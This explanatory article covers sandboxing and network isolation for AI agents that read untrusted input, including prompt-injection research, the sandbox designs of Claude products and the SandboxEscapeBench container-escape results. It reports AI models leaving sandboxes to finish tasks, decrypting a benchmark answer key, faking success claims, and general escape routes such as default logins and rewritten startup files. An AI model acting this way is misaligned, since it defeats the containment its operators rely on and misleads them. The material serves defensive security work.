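# Sandboxing and network isolation for AI agents that read untrusted input

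## How agents are attacked through what they read, and what a sandbox separates

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a command to run or an email to send. The program carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. People use agents to fix software, answer mail, search the web and sort through documents. Most of that work involves text that strangers may have written. This untrusted input can contain instructions that the model follows as though the agent's owner had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

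Sandboxing and network isolation limit the damage an agent can do after it follows a stranger's instructions, but they don't stop it from following them. A sandbox restricts which files, operating-system functions and network addresses the code inside it can use. Network isolation controls which machines the agent can reach and which can reach it. Much of this technology predates language models, since engineers have long run untrusted programs in jails and virtual machines. Some designs for agents that read email also reuse the demilitarised zone, a network segment between the internet and an internal network, with traffic filtered on both sides.

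### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs through. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and finally the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. The program executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model answers the user.

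Bolin's example is a request to add a diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. The model outputs a call to a command that prints the file. Codex runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt, directly after the record of the call. The prompt then contains the README along with the user's request and OpenAI's own instructions, so if the project came from the internet, a stranger has written part of the prompt.

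Attackers can reach an agent through the text it reads, and that text stays in the agent's context. Codex includes the conversation history, with tool outputs, in each later turn, so a sentence that entered at the third step can still affect the fortieth.

Attackers can plant instructions in places other than a README. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists proposed code changes, a project's version history, the rule files that coding agents load at startup, and responses from outside tools. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system or any contact with its owner. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a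 line of text in their CV instructing the model to approve it.

### Why the model has no reliable way to tell instructions from data

Developers do try to mark the difference. Each item in a Codex prompt has a label showing how much weight it should have. The system's instructions rank above the developer's, and the developer's rank above the user's. Developers also train models to treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

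David C explains why such labels are weaker than they look by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database cannot run the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and a label or warning is only more tokens. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy of older security writing, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it.

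This argument rests on how the models work, and training might still produce a model that respects the labels nearly every time. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels register inside the model at all. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the differences caused by the labels. They then put real user messages under the label for tool output.

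Across four models, the classifier gave text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and always less than a 20% probability of being tool output. Its scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate rose from 2% when the planted command registered least strongly as user text to 70% when it registered most strongly. The four were open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result may not fully carry over to the largest commercial systems.

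Most attacks on those systems fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models, and about 3% worked. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks from the same competition succeed less than 1% of the time against several newer models. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that capable automated attackers could still get the most robust models tested to follow instructions in tool output. That test measured obedience more than harm, since the planted instructions asked for irrelevant, mostly harmless actions. The researchers had also switched off the protections that sit outside the model for Google's Gemini models.

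Even if each attempt rarely works, attackers can raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly, and anyone can send as many attempts as they like to an agent that reads a public inbox. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering report from Anthropic, puts the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after a hundred attempts that adapt to earlier failures.

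### What a hijacked agent can do

The damage an attacker can do depends on the tools the agent can call. David C advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to all of them. For an agent that only summarises web pages, that means a bad summary. But coding agents commonly run with all the user's permissions. According to NVIDIA's security testers, an attacker who steers one on an open network can set up remote access to the machine, explore it, and steal source code and passwords.

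The most common kind of loss is exfiltration, which means moving data out to someone not entitled to it. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) takes a test for it from the programmer Simon Willison, with three conditions: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In one scenario from the article that meets all three, a company's internal issue tracker automatically takes in support tickets from the public. An attacker files a ticket asking for login tokens. An employee's agent reads the ticket, finds some tokens, and posts them in a publicly visible comment, so the attacker can get them without breaking into anything.

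Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, arrived at a stricter rule, which David C endorses: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads mail from strangers would then have only the tools its owner would give a stranger. The rule is sound, but a mail assistant that followed it strictly could do little beyond summarising. Most owners want more than that, so they need a way to limit the harm when an injection succeeds.

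### Attackers, overreaching models and careless users

Prompt injection is the main reason to sandbox an agent, but it isn't the only risk. Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts.

External attackers reach an agent through tools, files and the network. They can use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model, such as the program that runs the agent's loop.

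Model misbehaviour is harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. One model recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. The company does not expect this to fade as models improve, because better models make fewer plain mistakes but also find more ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

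User misuse ranges from malice to inattention. A user may ask the agent to bypass an annoying check, or run a destructive command without understanding it.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these groups. In a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. An attacker had written the instruction, but it reached the model from the user, with the user's authority, so a filter that checks tool output for strangers' instructions would have missed it. Such a filter also can't stop a model that oversteps on its own, because there is no planted instruction to detect.

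Anthropic found that asking the user to approve each action is a weak alternative to sandboxing. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, and they paid less attention as the requests increased. The company now also offers a second model that reviews commands automatically, but it lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent does more than the user wanted.

A limit on the environment works the same way whether an attacker, the model or a user caused the problem. If a password never enters the sandbox, none of them can extract it from there. Anthropic describes the aim as capping the blast radius, the most damage a compromised agent could do with its access.

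### Kinds of sandbox, and what each still shares

An ordinary program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware, memory and permissions. Each request to the kernel is a system call. In an escape, code inside a sandbox gains access to something the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach. The code has to get there through something the inside and outside share, which in simpler sandboxes is the kernel.

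The lightest sandboxes are policies that the operating system applies to a running program. Seatbelt does this on macOS. On Linux, bubblewrap gives a program a restricted view of the files and the network, while seccomp blocks chosen system calls. NVIDIA's testers want limits at this level or below, because an agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts but can't track any programs the command then launches. An operating-system policy covers those programs too. But the sandboxed program still calls the host's kernel, and the developers of gVisor, an alternative to this approach, say this leaves it "only one system call away from host compromise".

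A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but every system call they make goes to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* says the strength of containers depends on their setup, and its hardened example uses more than a dozen settings.

gVisor puts a substitute kernel in between. This is an ordinary program, written in a language that rules out the commonest class of memory errors, and it answers the sandboxed code's system calls itself. Some answers require help from the host, so gVisor makes system calls of its own, from a short list. An attacker would need to break gVisor first and then the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The price is speed. Pure computation runs at full pace, but Anthropic's guide puts simple system calls at about half speed and gives a slowdown of 10 to 200 times for work that constantly opens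 and closes files.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own complete kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, isolates it from the host. Code inside the virtual machine can attack that kernel without directly endangering the host, but software on the host simulates the machine's disks, network cards and other devices. The developers of QEMU, a widely used program for this purpose, identify those devices as the surface that a virtual machine can attack.

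A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the devices removed. Firecracker, built by Amazon Web Services, has no graphics, almost no support for older hardware and only a few simple simulated devices. It uses KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that acts as hypervisor, but replaces QEMU, which had more than 1.4 million lines of code at the time. *Firecracker*, the paper on the system, reports that a microVM starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory. That is fast enough for an operator to give each task a new machine and delete it afterwards.

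| Kind of sandbox | What the code inside has to itself | What it shares with the host | What an escape has to get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system policy (Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp) | A restricted set of files, system calls and network routes | The kernel, apart from the calls that the policy blocks | A flaw in the kernel or a gap in the policy |
| Container (Docker) | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel, and any host folders that the operator connects | A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting |
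| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A substitute kernel | A short list of system calls, a helper process that fetches files, a virtual network device | Flaws in gVisor and in the host's kernel together |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A full kernel and a few simulated devices | The hypervisor and a small program that supplies the devices | A flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the few devices |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | A full kernel and a broad range of simulated hardware | The hypervisor and a much larger body of device code | A flaw in the hypervisor or in any of the devices |

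The rows follow the usual order of strength, which is firmest between sandboxes that use the host's kernel directly and those that do not. Further down, experts disagree. NVIDIA recommends full virtualisation and considers gVisor's guarantees potentially weaker. Anthropic's guide rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly. gVisor's developers, who have an interest in the answer, argue in its *Security Model* that device code can be more complicated than a system call, and that the program supplying the devices often runs on the host without a sandbox of its own. A full virtual machine is also not obviously safer than a microVM when judged by what the sandbox shares with the host, since it exposes far more device code. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* nonetheless ranks virtual machines as a group highest for separation, because they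 have their own kernel.

Every kind of sandbox in the table also shares the processor with its host. gVisor relies on fixes in the hardware and the host's kernel to address attacks that read secrets through the processor's timing and caches.

A sandbox doesn't protect the parts of an agent that run outside it. Codex sandboxes its own command-line tool, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to supply their own protection. Claude Code's built-in sandbox likewise covers only shell commands. To put everything behind one boundary, an operator has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, or under an operating-system policy that applies to the entire program. Even then, poisoned text still gets in. For example, a connector to an issue tracker that runs in a well-isolated container still delivers whatever strangers write in the issues.

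### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues, because an attacker can use whichever is left open to get around the restriction on the other.

Suppose a sandbox stops an agent from changing anything outside its project folder but leaves the network open. An injected instruction can still get the agent to read the developer's SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other machines, and send them to an attacker. The attacker can then log in to those machines as the developer, even though nothing on the disk has changed. Hiding the keys would only partly help, because project folders often contain passwords and access tokens too, and the agent needs to read the project folder to do its job.

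An agent that can write to any file on the machine can get around a network allowlist, a short list of permitted destinations. Computers run certain files automatically, for instance whenever a user opens a new command window. A hijacked agent can add an instruction to one of these files, and when the user next opens a window, the instruction runs outside the sandbox with the user's full network access. Claude Code lets users turn off its file limits while keeping its network limits, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that a command can then rewrite startup files or Claude Code's own settings to widen its access on the next run. For that reason, a project's own settings files, which a stranger may have written, cannot turn off the file limits.

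## Three sandboxes in use: claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork

In its May 2026 report, Anthropic described a different sandbox for each of its three main agent products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses an operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine, where it needs the developer's files and tools. Claude Cowork, which does general office work for people who may never have typed a command, uses a virtual machine on the user's desktop.

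Cowork has changed since then, and many of its tasks now run in the cloud. The table shows the arrangements in late 2026, according to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and *Claude Cowork architecture overview*.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code, sandbox on | Cowork, local session | Cowork, cloud session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Anthropic's servers | The developer's machine, outside the sandbox | The user's machine, outside the VM | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
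| Code the agent runs | A temporary gVisor container | The developer's machine, under Seatbelt or bubblewrap | A Linux VM on the user's machine | The same sandbox as the loop |
| Visible files | Only those in the session | Almost the whole computer for reading; the project and a temporary folder for writing | Folders the user has connected | Copies of files from connected folders |
| Credentials | None from the user's machine | On disk, and readable unless the user hides them | In the computer's password store; the VM gets a session token | Session tokens that expire within hours |
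| Network | Depends on the account's network setting | Closed until someone approves a domain | An allowlist | An allowlist, enforced by a proxy outside the sandbox |

### claude.ai: a container on Anthropic's servers

A hijacked agent in claude.ai can't damage the user's disk, because none of its code runs on the user's computer. For the same reason, no agent in claude.ai can do work that needs that disk. The risk falls mainly on Anthropic, since one customer's code might attack the company's systems or another customer's session.

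Most of the security work before launch was therefore conventional: configuring networks, checking how internal services identify themselves to one another, and reviewing the software that manages the containers. Anthropic concentrated on the parts it had written itself, because well-funded attackers had already been testing gVisor and seccomp for years. This turned out to be the right priority, since in what the company calls its most consequential incident, its own proxy failed and let Cowork upload a user's files to an attacker's account.

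### Why approval prompts were not enough for Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected developers to cope with these requests, since they can read commands and already install strangers' code several times a week. Within weeks, they were paying less attention. The May report put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%.

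A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. The same article has better evidence from a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

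The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer on a real project. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts. Still, low stakes alone wouldn't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

Many users had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted Claude more often. Supervising this way depends on noticing when something is going wrong, which gets harder as commands get longer and the number of agents grows.

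### What the sandbox changed

The sandbox lets Claude run commands without asking, as long as they stay within limits on files and network access. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop. The sandbox improves security by limiting what unreviewed commands can do and giving users fewer requests to read. Users can change a setting to keep approving every command inside the sandbox, but they then lose the reduction in prompts.

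A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy that runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and checks the name of each destination. The list of approved domains starts empty, and by default the user is prompted to approve any new domain a command needs. The proxy normally doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends to an approved site.

The limits on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost any file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and cloud credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so users must name the ones they want hidden. They can also mask a credential, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved destinations. Claude Code's web version goes further and keeps the developer's login for the code-hosting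 service outside the sandbox. A proxy adds the login after checking, for example, that Claude is sending changes to the permitted branch of the project.

Claude Code's sandbox is designed to let commands run outside it in several cases. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without any check. Administrators can turn this option off. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment. Anthropic's documentation says the feature "is not a complete isolation boundary".

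The sandbox is also off by default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. A developer on one of those plans who changes no settings therefore has a classifier but no sandbox. This doesn't fit well with the company's May report, where it advises engineers to contain the agent before steering the model and describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

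Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the practical reason, which is that sandboxes take maintenance. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. The classifier did far better than people in the study with paid testers, blocking 89% of the same dangerous commands, but it still missed about one in nine. The 17% miss rate reported earlier for overeager actions is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real cases.

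### Project settings that acted before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project's settings take effect before the developer had answered. Claude Code read these settings as it started up, and they could include commands to run automatically.

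In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three flaws they found in project settings. Their account of the first differs slightly from Anthropic's, because in their test the command ran after the user had accepted the trust question, which gave no warning that accepting would run anything. The second flaw let a project approve its own outside tools, whose startup commands ran before the user could read the trust question. The third could send the user's API key, the password for Anthropic's paid programming service, to an attacker's server. A stolen key could expose files shared by a whole team.

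Anthropic fixed these flaws between August and December 2025, mainly by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer or give a clearer warning. Similar flaws appeared in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes how a project's settings could stop the trust question from appearing. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes how a malicious project could pass itself off as a folder the user had already trusted. This second flaw affected only versions released after the fix for CVE-2026-33068. Any new feature that reads from a project can introduce the same kind of flaw.

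Defences in the model couldn't have stopped the startup commands, because the model didn't choose to run them. Claude Code's built-in sandbox wouldn't have helped either, since commands from settings files run outside it with the user's full access. The direct remedy was to change the order of events at startup. A container or virtual machine around all of Claude Code would have limited the damage to whatever the developer had put inside, and a strict network allowlist on that container could have stopped the key from reaching an unknown server. Anthropic now advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

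### The phishing exercise

In the February 2026 exercise, Claude sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the defences Anthropic builds into the model had nothing unusual to detect. A human contractor with the same instructions would probably have followed them too. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the upload or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

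Claude Code's sandbox does only part of this by default. It would have let the command read the credentials file unless the user had already hidden it. The upload would have needed a new network destination, but in the ordinary approval mode the proxy lets the user decide whether to allow it, and this user had just pasted in the attacker's prompt. A strict allowlist is safer because it blocks unknown destinations without requesting approval.

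Auto mode may now also catch such a request. Anthropic has since put sending secrets to outside parties in a category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That weakens the claim that only the environment could help, but the classifier can still make mistakes. In the original tests of auto mode, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

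After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff then added a distinctive string of text to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Claude Cowork: a boundary for people who don't read commands

Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge whether commands were safe, so it gave Cowork a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. The first version ran inside a full virtual machine, using the hypervisor that comes with macOS or Windows. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine got a limited token for each session.

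Users could share a folder with read-only access, read and write access, or read and write access without deletion. A hijacked agent could still damage the contents of a writable folder, but the design was meant to keep the agent away from everything else until the user connected other services.

In Cowork's first design, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, so no program could exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, a privileged program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a tired user can get a command run without it.

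That design relied mostly on the hypervisor for isolation. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine. The other four are deliberately minimal. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the software, reported similar findings. It found that a background service had full privileges, that there were no firewall rules inside the virtual machine, and that the virtual machine boundary provided nearly all the isolation.

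### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

When the loop ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine fails, Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. Anthropic argues that the move had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses any code the agent runs can reach.

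That is true of the code, but in local sessions, according to Anthropic, the loop also reads and writes files in the connected folders and fetches web pages directly on the user's computer. Local tool servers, which connect Claude to other software, run there too. A permission system in the Claude app checks these actions, but no hypervisor separates them from the rest of the disk. A mistake in the app's checks could therefore expose any file the user can open. When the file tools ran inside the virtual machine, a similar mistake could have exposed only the folders shared with it.

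So Anthropic's argument depends on the app's permission checks working and on users or administrators choosing safe tool servers. There is some reason for doubt, because Anthropic says in the same report that established hypervisors and containers held up while the software it had built around them failed. However, the model has always run on Anthropic's servers and can act on the computer only through tool calls. A hijacked model can't simply run its own code on the host unless there's a flaw in the loop or a tool server.

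When the virtual machine is unavailable, Cowork does not run code but keeps its file and web tools. This is safer than Claude Code's default, which is to run commands without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start.

Researchers have since found problems in the local version. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a way to remove the network limits on Windows. Anthropic does not count this as a security issue because the attacker must already be running code on the computer. In *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports a route to files on a Mac that Anthropic has partly closed.

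### Cowork moves to the cloud

MacRumors' *Claude Cowork Expands to iPhone and the Web* (2026) reports that on July 7, 2026, Anthropic began letting people start Cowork tasks from the web and their phones and running those tasks on its servers. Since October 6, all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers, according to its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Organisations with existing desktop installations can still run tasks locally.

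Felix Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, gave mostly practical reasons, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*. He said users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and disliked that work stopped when they closed their laptops.

The cloud version runs the loop and the code behind one boundary again. Each session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that code in the sandbox can't reconfigure. The sandbox can't reach private network addresses, so an attacker who took it over couldn't use it directly to explore a company's internal systems. Access tokens for connected services, such as a mail account, never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers call those services from outside it.

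The desktop app now controls a task's access to the user's computer. When a task needs a local file, the app fetches a copy, but only from connected folders and only while the app is open. Its permission checks therefore matter as much as before.

The cloud version also sends copies of local files to Anthropic's servers. The model already ran there, so any text it read had to leave the computer, but now a whole file may leave when the model needs only part of it. Anthropic directs individual users to Claude Code if they want new tasks to stay on their own computers. Anthropic designed Claude Code for people who can judge commands, and its shell sandbox is off by default.

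### What isolation hid from companies' security teams

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on staff computers to watch for signs of an intrusion. Security teams at these companies who evaluated Cowork asked why the software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. Claude ran inside a virtual machine that looked like a single process from outside, and the isolation that contained Claude also prevented the EDR software from monitoring activity inside the machine.

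Moving the loop onto the host should have made some of Cowork's activity visible to EDR again, since file access and web requests in local sessions now happen on the host. The code Claude runs is still hidden inside the virtual machine. Even less is visible to EDR in cloud sessions, because the work happens on Anthropic's servers.

The Cloud Security Alliance had criticised Anthropic for leaving Cowork activity out of its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, which lets customers retrieve records for regulatory checks. Anthropic now says that the Compliance API covers Cowork and that administrators can export event data to their own monitoring tools.

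In May, Anthropic acknowledged that retrieving logs afterwards was not the same as live monitoring. Logs can also fail to reveal an attack. If a poisoned document leads an agent to send data out through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic advises companies that depend on endpoint monitoring to plan for this gap before they introduce Cowork.

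## Container escape measured: SandboxEscapeBench

The largest companies that host AI models typically run agents' code in microVMs or under gVisor. Much open-source agent software, and many of the tools developers run on their own machines, use ordinary Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. Researchers had catalogued more than 200 weaknesses in container software, but nobody had systematically tested whether an AI agent could find and use them. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, using a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. The team is from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

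SandboxEscapeBench had a real precedent. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model, while attempting a hacking exercise, found Docker's management interface exposed on the machine that hosted the test. The model used it to start new containers and read protected files. The interface had been exposed by mistake.

### A container inside a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench runs a container inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still separated from the researchers' real systems. The virtual machine's disk holds a file with a secret string (the flag), which should not be accessible from the container. Every command the agent issues runs in the container, so an agent that submits the correct flag must have escaped.

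A submitted flag counts only if it matches exactly. This strictness was necessary for some models. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run and claimed success in 87% of the runs it failed.

The agent gets a command line, a network connection and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container, but no search tool. The researchers tell it that it is in a container, that it should get out, and that it may do anything necessary, but not what is wrong with the container. Each task has a deliberate weakness, and the researchers wrote a reference solution for each to confirm that an agent could exploit it.

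SandboxEscapeBench has 18 tasks. Four concern orchestration, which here means Kubernetes, which starts and manages containers across many machines. Eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings, and six concern the host's kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. Two more experts later rated the tasks independently. Each pair of experts agreed on only 9 to 11 tasks, but their ratings never differed by more than two levels.

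The last two columns of this table give the share of runs in which the agent escaped.

| Level | Tasks | Typical weakness | Time for a professional | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, first results | Claude Mythos Preview, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | The container has full privileges or control of Docker itself | Under 10 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | One permission that is far too broad | 10 to 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
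| 3 | 7 | A less obvious permission, or a known flaw in the kernel or runtime | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | A known flaw in Kubernetes | 30 minutes to 1 hour | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 3 | A known flaw that takes deep knowledge of the system to exploit | 1 to 2 hours | 0% | 87% |

### Bad settings and unpatched flaws

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped every time at levels 1 and 2. Smaller models did much worse overall, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of its runs compared with 49% for Opus 4.5. But Haiku also escaped every time from a container with full privileges or control of Docker, so an attacker doesn't need a frontier model to exploit the worst configuration mistakes.

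Sorting the tasks by cause explains the results better than sorting them by level. Eight tasks depend only on bad settings, where the operator has given the container a privilege, a host folder or a management interface that it shouldn't have. The other ten depend on flaws made public between 2016 and 2024, which an operator could remove by updating. Opus 4.5 escaped in all 40 of its runs on the settings tasks, two of which are at level 3. It escaped in 4 of its 50 runs on the other ten tasks, all through the same kernel flaw from 2022.

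The full results in the updated paper also list two successes for Opus 4.5 on a level-5 kernel task, although the text still says no model succeeded at that level. During development, the researchers had caught Opus 4.5 solving that task through a different, easier flaw in the task's old kernel, which may explain the discrepancy.

Part of the difficulty was finding the weakness. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled. The same hint sped up GPT-5 early in a run but made little difference after about 100,000 tokens.

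Many runs also cost only about $1. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. That trend is an average over very different tasks, and an agent may make no progress on a particular flaw until it has used a certain number of tokens. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weakness as safe because an agent failed to exploit it with a small token budget.

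GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. However, GPT-5.2 also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and it refused or demanded authorisation in about 46% of all its runs. Its score therefore probably reflects reluctance as well as skill, and operators can't rely on that reluctance to prevent an escape when the model reads a well-written prompt injection.

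### Ways out that nobody planted

While the researchers were building the benchmark, models found four unintended routes to the flag. In two, the agent connected over the network from the container to the virtual machine and logged in with default credentials, which the makers of the virtual-machine software publish. In the other two, the researchers had chosen an old kernel for a particular flaw, and the agent used a different one.

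These accidents are better evidence of everyday risk than many of the scored tasks. Security specialists made the login mistakes while building an environment to hold agents that would try to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first results, makes a similar point about how easily gaps appear in container setups. The researchers fixed the login problem by turning off passwords and replacing the default keys. Until then, the strength of the container hardly mattered, because the agent could reach the host over the network and already knew how to log in.

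### Claude Mythos Preview solves every task

Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested a new group of models with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts and escaped in 84% of its runs overall. On the settings tasks it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, much as Opus 4.5 had. The large change was on the unpatched flaws, where it succeeded in 37 of 50 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each escaped in 64% to 68% of their runs overall, and none solved either level-4 task.

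Some of this gain may come from the larger budget, since Opus 4.5 had only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The jump also looks bigger than it was because the paper gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5. The 49% is the share of runs that succeeded (44 of 90). In the update, the researchers say that Opus 4.5 "succeeded on 56% of samples" and compare this with 100% for Mythos Preview. The 56% matches the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once (10 of 18, counting the disputed level-5 task). So the improvement was from 49% to 84% of runs, or from 56% to 100% of tasks.

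Mythos Preview did far better at level 5 than at level 4. This could be partly chance, since level 4 has only two tasks, but it also suggests that the time a human expert needs is at best a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, the agent's attack crashed the container or the virtual machine around it, so the agent could issue no more commands. The same thing happened in 65% of Opus 4.6's failed runs, 63% of GPT-5.4 Pro's and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The researchers count a crash as a failure to escape because, in a real deployment, it would attract attention and end the agent's access.

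This scoring is fair for measuring escapes, but it understates the damage. Some attacks disabled the whole virtual machine, which on a shared server would have stopped every other container. The scoring also makes the containers look sturdier than they were, since Mythos Preview never ran out of budget while the sandbox was still working. The public tasks can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, though AISI keeps a private set for its own evaluations.

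### Containers without a planted weakness

Every container in the scored tasks had a known weakness by design, so the success rates don't show how often agents can escape containers in normal use. No task required the agent to discover a new flaw. Nothing monitored the agents, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing.

The models also escaped, as AISI puts it, "when prompted to do so". An attacker who relies on prompt injection must first get the model to obey, and most such attempts fail. But o1 was only trying to finish its exercise when it used the exposed Docker interface, and Anthropic has reported that Claude models left a sandbox to complete a task. The benchmark may also understate what agents can do, because its agents had no web search or long-term memory.

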